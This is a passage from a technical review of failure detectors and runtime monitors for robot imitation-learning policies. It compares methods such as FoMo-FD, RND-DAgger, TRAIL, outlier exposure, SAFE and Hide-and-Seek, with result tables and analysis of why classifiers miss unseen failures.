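A needle can slip in a robot's grip without any single image looking strange, so Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) score short sequences in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their detector, FoMo-FD, takes four recent images and the next four commands, and checks whether the image that follows is a plausible result. It uses a flow model trained on successful demonstrations to turn that image back into noise, and gives a high failure score if the noise lies far from the centre of the noise distribution. This resembles logpZO, except that the flow depends on the earlier images and the commands.

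The experiments used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Two tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were in simulation, and two more, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt, were on real hardware. Each task had 19 successful calibration rollouts and a false alarm limit of 5%, so the threshold was the highest calibration peak. The test set contained 80 successes and 320 failures of 20 kinds, none of which the detector had trained on.

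| Detector | Failures caught, wrist camera | Failures caught, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| FoMo-FD without the commands | 83.4% | 46.9% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 47.2% |
| RND | 42.2% | 25.0% |

All of these produced false alarms in less than 4% of successes. When the needle slipped, the wrist-camera version of FoMo-FD caught all 20 failures, while logpZO caught 4. When the camera froze, FoMo-FD caught 9 of 10, while logpZO caught only 1 because a frozen image looks normal by itself. A simple check for repeated images would also catch a frozen camera. On average, the alarm came about a second after the failure began.

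The results depend heavily on the camera's position. From the fixed camera, FoMo-FD did no better than logpZO, probably because the instrument's contact with the needle or tissue is hard to see from a distance. Huang and colleagues induced 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the failures that the policy produced on its own. The second figure is a better guide to ordinary use. All the demonstrations came from one operator, so the detector might flag another surgeon's style as anomalous.

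### Using unfamiliarity to request help

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda et al., 2024) uses RND to decide when an expert should take over during training, as FIRE does with its discriminator. In the paper's method, RND-DAgger, the expert takes control when the RND score of the current state passes a threshold. The policy regains control only after the score has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps, which prevents rapid switching. In the experiments, the threshold was twice the average score on the training data, a rule that offers no guarantee about false alarms.

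After each round, the policy and the RND predictor retrain on the enlarged dataset. States where the expert has already helped therefore become familiar and stop triggering requests for help. This assumes that the policy has learned what to do in those states, which RND does not measure.

The team compared RND-DAgger with EnsembleDAgger and with LazyDAgger, which keeps only EnsembleDAgger's check on the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. The tasks were a racing game, a maze and a simulated running robot, with computer programs as the experts:

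| | Racing: success | Racing: handovers | Maze: success | Maze: handovers | Running: handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 95.2% | 2,785 | 62.6% | 2,871 | 1,452 |
| LazyDAgger | 93.9% | 3,437 | 57.5% | 1,238 | 312 |
| RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 368 | 71.7% | 1,214 | 708 |

RND-DAgger greatly reduced the number of handovers in the racing game without a clear change in success, and did best in the maze. On the running robot, LazyDAgger needed fewer than half as many handovers as RND-DAgger, although its policy scored slightly lower. Counting handovers also understates how much work the expert does under the other two methods because, as tested, their distance check needs the expert's action even while the policy is in control.

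Biré and colleagues also ran the racing task with a human expert and compared RND-DAgger with the human-gated HG-DAgger. The policies performed about equally well after a similar number of demonstrations, but RND-DAgger took much less of the expert's time. The expert didn't have to watch between requests, so the game could run faster than normal. FIRE lacks this comparison, which is easier to arrange in a game than on a robot because a game can pause until the expert is ready. Biré and colleagues warn that an immediate takeover may be impossible or dangerous in complex real-time settings, and suggest predicting the need for help early enough to alert the expert.

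## Why a trained classifier can miss failures it has not seen

A discriminator can learn from examples to recognise dropped blocks, but those examples may not prepare it for a different failure. Suppose its negative examples show the arm dropping the block or missing it, and one day the arm's elbow sweeps the plate off the table. The argument that the alarm may stay silent has four steps:

1. Training determines the score only for pairs like those in at least one of the two datasets.
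2. A new failure can produce pairs unlike those in either dataset.
3. The score of such pairs depends on how the network extends the pattern it learned elsewhere.
4. That extension can produce a score near 1, so the new failure can look expert.

A classifier can miss a failure it was not trained on, but it will not necessarily do so. The likelihood of a miss depends on the network, its inputs, and how much the new failure has in common with the failures in its training data.

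### Extending the score beyond the data

In the ditch example, let the centre of the road be at 0 m and the edge 2 m to the right, with the ditch beyond it. The ideal scores are 0.67 at the centre and 0.50 at the edge. A network computes a raw output z and converts it to a score with D = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so z must be 0.69 at the centre and 0 at the edge.

Suppose neither the expert nor the policy ever drove left of the centre. If the network continues the straight line through those two points, z rises by 0.35 for every metre to the left. Ten metres out, among the trees, z is 4.2 and the score is 0.98, higher than anywhere the expert drove. On the right, z keeps falling past the ditch, so the field on the far side scores near 0 and the alarm works there. The training data does not determine either score.

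*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this behaviour is general. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. If we keep scaling up an input, it eventually stays in one region. From then on the raw outputs for the classes change at constant rates, so the gap between them grows without limit and the probability of one class approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have outputs with identical slopes in that region. For a discriminator, that class could be either "expert" or "non-expert", because the theorem doesn't determine which one it is.

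Recalibrating the outputs afterwards, for example by dividing them all by a constant, doesn't solve the problem, because the gap still grows without limit.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, but joint angles and pixel brightness are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested bounded inputs. They scaled up images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped the pixels to the valid range. For each of four networks with ordinary training, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. Networks can also be overconfident on real images. One trained to recognise ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on new photographs of the kinds of object it had learned.

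A radial basis function network extrapolates differently because it adds up bumps centred on the training points. The bumps fade to nothing far from all of these points, and Hein and colleagues prove that every class then gets nearly the same probability, which for a discriminator means a score of about 0.5. This is better than 0.98, but the edge of the road also scores 0.5, so an operator couldn't tell whether a state was never visited or equally common in both datasets.

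### New failures that resemble old ones

The second step of the argument is weaker for failures that share features with known ones. If a nut slips out of the gripper early in one rollout and late in another, the two failures look much the same apart from where they happen.

Whether a network can use the similarity between a new failure and those in its training data depends on how its inputs describe the scene. Suppose the robot always dropped the block 30 cm from its base in the training data, and now drops it at 50 cm. If the network receives only absolute positions, the new drop is far from every example. If it also receives the distance between gripper and block, the old and new drops all show a closed gripper 12 cm above the block, and the network will probably recognise the new one. But this distance doesn't help when the arm carries a firmly held block to the wrong place.

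Regularisation can also limit how the score changes away from the training examples. Suppose the score can change by at most 0.1 per centimetre. If a dropped block scores 0.1 in one place, a drop up to 3 cm away scores at most 0.4, so the alarm would catch it too. But if an expert pair scores 0.9, a failure 3 cm away must score at least 0.6, so the alarm may miss it. Smoothness makes the score more predictable near the examples, but it helps only if the new failure is closer to known failures than to expert behaviour. FIRE's gradient penalty discourages steep changes but doesn't guarantee either bound.

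Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect without failure data partly because they thought classifiers trained on particular failures might not generalise to unseen ones. They did not train such a classifier for comparison.

### Features that give the label away

A discriminator can also fail in familiar scenes, because it can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the two datasets, even one unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied this in simulated robot arms that learned from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay on the table. The GAIL discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration.

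Two further experiments support this explanation. GAIL learned much better when the practice episodes began with block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer revealed the label. Żołna and colleagues also recorded 25 new demonstrations and scored them with the discriminator. The new demonstrations scored below 0.5, while those used in training scored close to 1, so an alarm with FIRE's cut-off would have halted the expert. This result is much worse than GAIL's in the DiffAIL tests, probably because camera images and extra objects contain many more irrelevant details to memorise.

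General-purpose regularisation doesn't stop the discriminator from relying on irrelevant features. To reward lifting, the discriminator has to locate the red block in the image, and the same ability lets it memorise the positions of the other two blocks. If the irrelevant feature is easier to learn, stronger regularisation can make the network rely on it more. Random changes to the images' colour and cropping were necessary for good results with the extra blocks, but they weren't enough for GAIL.

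The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Once the arm lifts the block as the expert does, the discriminator can no longer use the lifting to tell the datasets apart, and only irrelevant differences remain. Żołna and colleagues reduced this effect by stopping practice episodes early, so that successful behaviour stayed rare among the negatives.

Their main remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten images of each demonstration and each practice episode. The arm has barely moved by then, so any differences between the two groups must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator separates these early images with at least 50% accuracy, TRAIL reverses its loss on them so that it unlearns the differences it was using. With the extra blocks, TRAIL earned about 180 points out of 200, compared with about 30 for GAIL with early stopping. Without them, TRAIL earned about 155 and GAIL with early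 stopping about 165. TRAIL's discriminator also gave new demonstrations about the same scores as old ones.

The assumption about early images may not hold when the discriminator is used as an alarm. If a rollout fails because the block starts out of reach, the first image contains the evidence, and TRAIL would train the discriminator to ignore it.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) also divides a discriminator's features into causal and spurious ones. It assumes that the training data come from several settings and favours features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. This avoids picking out irrelevant images by hand, but the method would not exclude a feature that misleads in the same way in every setting.

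#### Separating appearance from quality

Another approach trains separate classifiers for who is acting and whether the behavior is good. *Domain-Adversarial and -Conditional State Space Model for Imitation Learning* (Okumura, Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) simulates a connector-insertion task in which the expert's images show human fingers and the learner's show robot fingers. An ordinary discriminator can tell the two apart by the fingers alone, so the paper adds a third dataset of poor attempts that also show human fingers. An *optimality discriminator* learns to separate the expert's data from the other two sets, while a *domain discriminator* learns to separate human from robot images.

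The poor attempts alone would not stop the optimality discriminator from relying on appearance. The loss gives the expert data twice the weight of each of the other sets, so a discriminator that used only the fingers' appearance would score human fingers 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 and robot fingers 0. The image encoder therefore has to remove the appearance before it passes the encoded state to the optimality discriminator. Okumura and colleagues trained the encoder to make the domain discriminator fail. They also supplied the human-or-robot label separately to the network that reconstructs the images, so the encoded state doesn't need to contain it.

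Their system scored 50.5 on the connector task using only rewards from the optimality discriminator. A system that added a discriminator to an ordinary image encoder, and also used the task's own reward, scored 2.1. Most of the gain came from supplying the label. When their system used both kinds of reward, it scored 40.2 with the domain discriminator's training signal and 40.9 without it. A stronger signal did help on this task. These scores measure policy performance, so the benefit for an alarm is untested.

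One-class detectors can also use the wrong features. In FAIL-Detect, for example, the scores followed the gripper more than the camera images. Such a score may stay normal when the gripper closes at the right moment but holds nothing.

### Monitors with readable rules

Shortcuts are hard to find inside a neural network, but if a monitor is made of explicit rules, people can read which features it uses. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations* (Müller, Böcking and Färber, 2022) fits a decision tree that predicts the expert's action from the state. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "if the gripper is open and less than 1 cm above the block, close it". The monitor replaces any action that breaks a rule, but it could raise an alarm instead.

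To keep the list short, Müller and colleagues filter the rules by two measures. *Support* is the share of demonstrated states to which a rule applies, and *confidence* is the share of those states in which the expert took the action that the rule prescribes. The filtered lists contain only rules with support above 0.5% and confidence above 95%. With 15,000 recorded steps, a rule must cover more than 75 of them. An emergency manoeuvre that takes up 40 steps therefore has either no rule or a broader one that mostly describes ordinary situations.

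They tested the monitor on an untrained agent that acted at random, with another trained program as the expert:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart:** without the monitor the agent's reward varied between 8 and 95. With the unfiltered rules it matched the expert in some episodes, and the lowest dip was to 167.
- **Landing a spacecraft:** the rules helped, but the results varied widely. The expert always aimed for the landing pad, even from far away, so the rules forced the agent into risky manoeuvres that ended in crashes.
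- **Walking on two legs:** the rules brought no improvement. The expert itself often failed, and Müller and colleagues suspect that the task is too complex for such rules.

An engineer reading the landing rules could notice that they put reaching the pad ahead of landing safely, which would be much harder to discover in a discriminator. But being readable doesn't make the rules cover new situations. Müller and colleagues state that the monitor can guarantee safe behaviour only if the demonstrations cover every critical state, and that only the expert can check whether they do. With camera images, an engineer could read a rule about the brightness of individual pixels but not understand what it means.

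### Known failures can make other failures harder to detect

Adding a few real failures to the training data can hurt detection as well as help it. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained on normal data alone with versions that also received labelled anomalies, using six models and three real datasets: images of clothing, satellite measurements and records of misused radio spectrum. The additional labels improved the detection of some kinds of anomaly and worsened that of others.

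The *relative scoring bias* measures the effect as the difference between the two detectors' true positive rates at the same false alarm rate. It has a simple formula if the scores are normally distributed. To apply it to an invented example, suppose that a high score means failure, that successful rollouts have a mean score of 0, and that the scores of both successes and failures have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

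| Detector | Mean score of drops | Drops caught | Mean score of stalls | Stalls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on successes only | 2 | 64% | 2 | 64% |
| Trained on successes and drops | 4 | 99% | 1 | 26% |

The additional training raises detection of drops by 35 percentage points and lowers detection of stalls by 38. This could happen if the network learns to rely on the distance between gripper and block, which separates drops from successes very well, and loses sensitivity to whether the arm is still moving. A test set with only drops would show a large improvement. If half the failures were stalls, the detector would catch about 63% of them all, slightly fewer than before.

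Ye and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough to estimate the difference reliably. The number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. But the proof assumes that the anomalies used for testing are representative of those the detector will face, and an engineer who had such a sample could train on it. In practice, an engineer can at most report results separately for each known failure mode and check whether training on one worsens the results on the others.

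For robots, the bias can come from the way people collect failures. A half-trained policy may mostly miss the block, while the finished policy grasps it reliably but puts it in the wrong place. A discriminator trained on the early failures could then be worse at catching the later ones than a detector trained without any failures.

### Adding background negatives

The most direct answer to the argument about extrapolation is to put some examples where there are none. Suppose 10% of the non-expert data on the road now comes from random positions, spread evenly over the four cells:

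| Cell | Expert visits | Original negatives | Original score | Negatives with 10% background | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.385 | 0.68 |
| Edge | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.205 | 0.49 |
| Ditch | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.385 | 0 |
| Far side | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.025 | 0 |

The far side now has an ideal score of 0, and the other scores hardly change. The edge's score falls just below 0.5, so the cut-off would need to be slightly lower. The background must also cover every place the car might go. If it leaves out the trees on the left, their score is still uncontrolled.

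Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, explain what happens if *all* the negatives come from a known background distribution. Let h(x) be the density of normal data relative to the background at x, and let s be the share of normal examples in the training data. The earlier formula for datasets of unequal size then becomes

P(normal | x) = s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s)

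With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier accepts x as normal exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. It therefore finds the region where normal data is denser than a chosen level, which the engineer sets through the proportions of the data. In the road example, an even background puts probability 0.25 in each cell, so h is 0.80/0.25 = 3.2 in the centre, 0.8 at the edge and 0 elsewhere. With equal amounts of expert and background data, the level is 1 and the alarm flags the edge. With twice as much expert data as background data, the level falls to 0.5 and the alarm no longer flags the edge.

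With only background negatives, the discriminator becomes a one-class detector trained by classification. Steinwart and colleagues point out that this lets us compare detectors by their classification error on new normal and background data, without any labelled anomalies. Like other one-class detectors, this discriminator learns nothing from known failures. The 10% mixture does learn from them, but it would still flag harmless states that are new.

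The choice of background also determines what counts as anomalous. Steinwart and colleagues note that many common methods implicitly assume a uniform background. Where neither the normal data nor the background has any density, they define h as 0, which makes those points anomalous. A trained network doesn't follow that convention, so it can still score unseen failures there as normal.

#### Why random negatives are not enough for images

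Four cells are easy to cover, but camera images are not. Almost every random image looks like static, and hardly any shows a plate on the floor. Hein and colleagues measured how far random images help. They trained networks in which half of each batch was noise, with an extra loss for being confident about it. A stricter version searched around each noise image for the variation that produced the highest confidence and trained on that. The average confidence of the network for ten kinds of object, where 10% is the lowest possible, was:

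| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same objects | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Objects from a different collection | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Training on noise greatly reduced the network's confidence on noise and house numbers, but had almost no effect on photographs of other objects or classrooms. A robot's failure resembles these harder cases, because the table, arm and lighting are as usual and only one object is out of place. Even training on worst-case noise did not remove the effect that the theorem describes. The network still became 99.9% confident when images were scaled up far enough, typically by a factor of 45 instead of 8.

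*Outlier exposure* replaces the noise with real examples from other sources. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the network trains on its original loss plus a second loss, weighted by λ, on a large set of outliers that includes none of the test outliers. The paper reports that what the network learns from this set generalizes to kinds of outlier it did not train on.

For a robot, the training outliers could be recordings of other tasks. But if those come from a different laboratory, the network can distinguish them by the table or the wallpaper and learn nothing about failure. Such shortcuts would be harder to use if the recordings came from the same scene, with objects in the wrong places or the arm moving at random. The engineer still has to think of how things might be out of place, though perhaps less exactly than when listing every failure.

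### Checking familiarity before trusting the classifier

Instead of correcting the score in unfamiliar states, a monitor can avoid relying on it there. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, combine a familiarity check with a failure classifier, and apply both to predicted future states. At each moment the monitor does the following:

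1. An encoder compresses the camera images and the robot's own sensor readings into a short list of numbers.
2. A learned model of the world, together with the policy, simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long.
3. The monitor measures how far the predicted states lie from the nearest states in the human demonstrations. If the average distance exceeds a threshold, it asks for help.
4. Otherwise, the failure classifier judges the same predictions. A state counts as failing if the average result exceeds 0.6.
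5. If at least five of the last ten states count as failing, the monitor asks for help.

Unlike FIRE's rule, this one does not require the warnings to be consecutive. The order of the checks also matters for the extrapolation argument, because the classifier's score is used only in states that resemble the demonstrations. In the plate example, the familiarity check should detect that the plate is missing, whatever score the classifier would have given.

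The classifier learns from human interventions, so the robot doesn't have to complete its failures. States just before an intervention count as failures. States during an intervention are a separate class, because they often look like failures even though the human is already correcting them. Ordinary robot behaviour is the third class. Liu and colleagues found that three classes made the classifier more accurate than two.

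Some failures could still pass both checks. If the robot sets the block down a centimetre from its proper place, the scene is close to the demonstrations, and if no operator ever intervened for that mistake, the classifier has not been trained to flag it. The encoder might also discard the detail that makes a state unfamiliar. The simulated futures come from a learned network, which also has to extrapolate when the robot is already in an unfamiliar state.

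#### What the combination achieved

The experiments covered two simulated tasks, fitting a nut on a peg and threading, and two on a real arm, packing a coffee pod and assembling gears. A human watched everything in the first round to supply the intervention labels. In the next two rounds the human stepped in only when the monitor asked. The main competitor, ThriftyDAgger, asks for help when an ensemble of policies disagrees or when a learned estimate of risk is high. Success rates in the third round, with human help included, were:

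| Task | Liu and colleagues | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | 100% | 88.1% |
| Threading | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly | 82.9% | 70.0% |

Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions similar for all methods. ThriftyDAgger also combines a sign of novelty with a sign of risk, so the combination alone can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues attribute it to predicting ahead, which makes the requests for intervention more timely. They also found that the ensemble raised many false alarms when the gripper was about to open or close, and that ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate rose as a task progressed, so a fixed threshold was wrong either early or late in the task.

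In a separate test, an operator watched complete rollouts and intervened whenever a state seemed unsafe. The team measured the overlap between these interventions and the monitor's predictions as the number of steps both marked divided by the number either marked. The overlap was between 0.21 and 0.32, higher than for any competitor but still low. If each marked ten steps, 0.28 would mean they agreed on only about four. The comparison also favours the new monitor, because it had trained on human interventions and the competitors had not.

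In the most relevant experiment, Liu and colleagues removed one check at a time in the two simulated tasks. The full monitor led to a higher success rate than either the familiarity check or the failure classifier alone. They suggest that the familiarity check catches large departures and the classifier catches small mistakes at critical moments, much as FIRE's discriminator and the ensemble seemed to catch different failures. The result supports using both checks, but only one operator took part in each task, and the team did not test whether the familiarity check would catch a kind of failure withheld from the classifier's training.

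## Experiments on unseen tasks, environments and failure modes

When researchers report that a failure detector generalises, they can mean four different things, depending on what they kept out of its training data. Take a detector trained on rollouts of the block task in which the robot succeeds, drops the block or misses it:

| Test | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New rollouts | Only the rollout | The robot drops the block again, from a slightly different height |
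| New task | The objects and the instruction | The robot drops a cup on the way to a shelf |
| New environment | The surroundings | The robot drops the block in another kitchen |
| Withheld failure mode | The way of failing | The arm's elbow sweeps the plate off the table |

In a new task or environment, even successful behaviour looks different from the training data, so false alarms become a serious risk. Withholding a failure mode from training doesn't change successful behaviour, so the main risk is a missed failure. A detector can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. FIRE's evaluation used new rollouts, whose failures probably resembled those in its training data.

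### New tasks: reading a policy's internal features

A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the knife and put it on the plate", and outputs movements. One model handles many tasks, so training a separate detector for each task is impractical. *SAFE* presents a single detector for all of them. Its input is the list of numbers from the policy's last layer, which the policy then converts into an action.

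The idea came from a plot of these numbers for a policy called π0-FAST on ten simulated household tasks. Failing rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the numbers stayed outside this zone while the robot worked normally, then entered it after the robot dropped a pot. A detector that learned this region from some tasks might therefore recognise failures in others.

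The detector has two versions. SAFE-MLP gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores over the rollout. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. Both are very small, to limit overfitting to the training tasks, and take less than a millisecond per decision.

To test on new tasks in simulation, *SAFE* held out three of the ten tasks in the LIBERO-10 benchmark and one of four tasks for each of two robots in the SimplerEnv benchmark. On a real arm, it collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three of the tasks. It repeated the experiments with different random choices of held-out tasks, three times in simulation and five times on the real arm.

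The table gives the area under the ROC curve in percent, with the standard deviation across these repetitions. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how close the policy's current features are to stored features from successes and from failures, without using a network of its own.

| Policy and setting | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, new tasks | Nearest neighbours, seen tasks | Nearest neighbours, new tasks |
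|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7 ± 2.4 | 73.5 ± 5.4 | 67.1 ± 2.7 | 69.5 ± 6.1 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 90.1 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 5.7 | 92.1 ± 1.7 | 84.6 ± 4.9 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 ± 7.4 | 73.3 ± 11.9 | 75.8 ± 6.2 | 70.3 ± 16.8 |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5 ± 4.5 | 84.8 ± 8.1 | 90.2 ± 4.1 | 71.3 ± 12.0 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8 ± 2.6 | 64.2 ± 5.9 | 80.2 ± 5.1 | 59.5 ± 5.8 |

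In simulation, SAFE-MLP lost at most 10 percentage points on new tasks and averaged 78.0%, compared with 73.9% for nearest neighbours, the best competitor. That lead is smaller than most of the standard deviations for new tasks. All detectors were tested on the same choices of held-out tasks, so the differences between them may vary less than their individual scores, but the paper doesn't report those differences separately.

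On the real arm, SAFE-MLP lost 23 points. A likely reason is that the simulated tasks shared failure modes, while the real tasks did not. When π0-FAST failed in LIBERO-10, its movements mostly became unstable and the arm wandered out of view. OpenVLA tended to freeze or shake. These failures can occur in any task, so those in the held-out tasks were probably similar to those in the detector's training data. The real tasks ranged from closing a door to unfolding a cloth, and a plot of the features no longer showed a clear separation between successes and failures. *SAFE* suggests that these failures may have had no common meaning. If so, the detector can recognise a known failure mode in a new task but struggles when the failure mode is also new. Confirming this would require results for each failure mode, but the paper reports them only by task split.

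As in FIRE's evaluation, a detector that only tracked elapsed time could have scored well here, because LIBERO-10 ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds. To prevent this, *SAFE* cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one.

Two other results suggest caution about using the detector as an alarm. The team set its thresholds by conformal prediction on successes from the seen tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five settings, because successes on those tasks came from different conditions. SAFE-MLP also flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures in LIBERO-10 after the first step, before the robot could have made a visible mistake. At that point the score can only reflect the starting scene, the instruction and the policy's initial plan. The detector may have learned to recognise awkward starting positions, which would be useful, or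 only which tasks are hard, which would help much less with a new task.

### Detectors that subtract one distance from another

The comparison in *SAFE* includes RND and logpZO, which the FAIL-Detect study had used as one-class detectors. For each method, the researchers instead trained one copy on successes and another on failures, then subtracted the failure copy's score from the success copy's. The nearest-neighbour detector similarly subtracts the distance to the failures from the distance to the successes.

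This gives every method the same data, which is fair, but it changes how a detector responds to anything new. Suppose an alarm sounds above a score of 2:

| Situation | Distance from successes (one-class score) | Distance from failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Familiar failure | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| New task going well | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| New kind of failure | 10 | 9 | 1 |

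The one-class detector flags everything except the familiar success, so it catches the new failure but also raises a false alarm on the new task. The difference score does not flag the new task, but it misses the new failure because subtracting removes the reaction to novelty that makes a one-class detector attractive. Poor results from difference-based detectors on new tasks are therefore not evidence that a one-class detector would also have done badly.

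### New tasks: twelve detectors compared

When Park and colleagues tested Hide-and-Seek, the detector that learns from the highest score in each rollout, they also gave failure data to the distance-based detectors. They used two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-10 and VLABench, and in each they trained on seven tasks and held out three. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three random choices of held-out tasks.

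| Detector | OpenVLA, seen | OpenVLA, new | π0, seen | π0, new | π0.5, seen | π0.5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on successes and failures* | | | | | | |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85.2 ± 5.1 | 83.4 ± 3.6 | 88.5 ± 4.1 | 89.2 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 7.5 | 71.3 ± 3.5 |
| SAFE-MLP | 82.3 ± 3.6 | 77.5 ± 6.2 | 87.0 ± 3.8 | 80.1 ± 8.3 | 78.8 ± 11.1 | 64.1 ± 2.9 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 67.0 ± 10.0 | 68.6 ± 13.3 | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 60.9 ± 5.7 | 62.9 ± 1.2 | 48.4 ± 6.3 |
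| *Difference of two distances* | | | | | | |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8 ± 6.0 | 63.9 ± 8.0 | 58.0 ± 4.0 | 62.3 ± 3.5 | 53.5 ± 2.3 | 70.4 ± 7.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 67.0 ± 3.8 | 51.3 ± 6.4 | 78.8 ± 4.3 | 63.4 ± 5.4 | 63.7 ± 7.6 | 61.1 ± 10.1 |
| logpZO | 65.8 ± 9.1 | 54.5 ± 2.8 | 78.6 ± 4.0 | 68.1 ± 5.0 | 61.8 ± 6.7 | 67.4 ± 3.0 |
| RND | 52.6 ± 3.9 | 50.9 ± 5.1 | 70.6 ± 6.7 | 52.0 ± 3.1 | 62.8 ± 0.7 | 55.1 ± 4.4 |
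| PCA-KMeans | 53.4 ± 3.1 | 48.6 ± 1.9 | 59.1 ± 14.0 | 46.1 ± 9.3 | 64.2 ± 5.2 | 61.6 ± 6.5 |
| *Variation among sampled actions* | | | | | | |
| EigenScore | 66.3 ± 3.4 | 67.1 ± 4.4 | 69.1 ± 5.7 | 61.3 ± 14.3 | 55.3 ± 2.7 | 56.6 ± 1.7 |
| STAC | 66.5 ± 5.7 | 62.4 ± 6.2 | 61.9 ± 6.8 | 49.0 ± 4.4 | 61.5 ± 5.8 | 59.1 ± 1.7 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 60.7 ± 7.1 | 60.4 ± 8.7 | 67.2 ± 7.4 | 60.9 ± 6.6 | 59.6 ± 3.2 | 59.1 ± 1.8 |
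| Cluster entropy | 55.2 ± 3.0 | 57.0 ± 6.4 | 54.8 ± 9.6 | 73.2 ± 15.8 | 62.9 ± 5.0 | 52.6 ± 5.5 |

Hide-and-Seek had the highest average in every column. With OpenVLA and π0, both tested on LIBERO-10, it did about as well on new tasks as on seen ones. With π0.5, tested on VLABench, it scored 14 points lower on new tasks, where its lead over nearest neighbours was small relative to the standard deviations.

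By contrast, the nearest-neighbour detector scored higher on new tasks than on seen ones with π0.5 (70.4% against 53.5%). Leaving tasks out of the training data is unlikely to have made the detector better at them. The four detectors in the last group compare ten actions sampled from the policy and need no training, so any difference between their scores on seen and new tasks must come from the tasks themselves or from the alarm thresholds. One of them, cluster entropy, scored 18 points higher on new tasks with π0 and 10 points lower with π0.5, so changes of this size can occur without any learning.

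Much of the nearest-neighbour detector's improvement on new tasks seems to come from how its thresholds were set. Park and colleagues also report an accuracy that weights successes and failures by how common they are, and on seen tasks this detector scored only 38%. Since π0.5 failed in most rollouts, the detector must have missed most failures and left most successes unflagged, so its threshold was probably too high. The thresholds for new tasks came from a different set of successful rollouts, and the weighted accuracy on those tasks was 68%. A comparison over all possible thresholds, like the one in *SAFE*, would show whether the detector ranked rollouts better on new tasks.

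Rollout length may also have affected the LIBERO-10 figures. Park and colleagues describe no step that cuts rollouts to equal length, and when they calibrate the threshold they extend short successes by repeating the final score. SAFE-MLP's score is a running total, which favours flagging long rollouts. This would fit the timing of its alarms. In OpenVLA's new tasks, they came late by an average of 27% of the rollout's length. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came slightly before the failure began, on average, so extra time at the end probably helped it less. (GPT-5.2 marked when each failure began. Four researchers who reviewed 76 of the videos agreed with it in 91% of their ratings, though they could see its answer while judging.)

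Park and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real arm, with four tasks involving coloured cubes and four involving toy kitchen objects. They trained on three tasks from each group and held out the fourth:

| Detector | Cubes, seen | Cubes, new | Kitchen, seen | Kitchen, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 96.6 | 91.4 | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| SAFE-MLP | 99.2 | 79.7 | 78.4 | 87.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.3 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 59.5 |
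| logpZO | 69.9 | 66.0 | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.4 | 65.8 | 69.3 | 64.4 |

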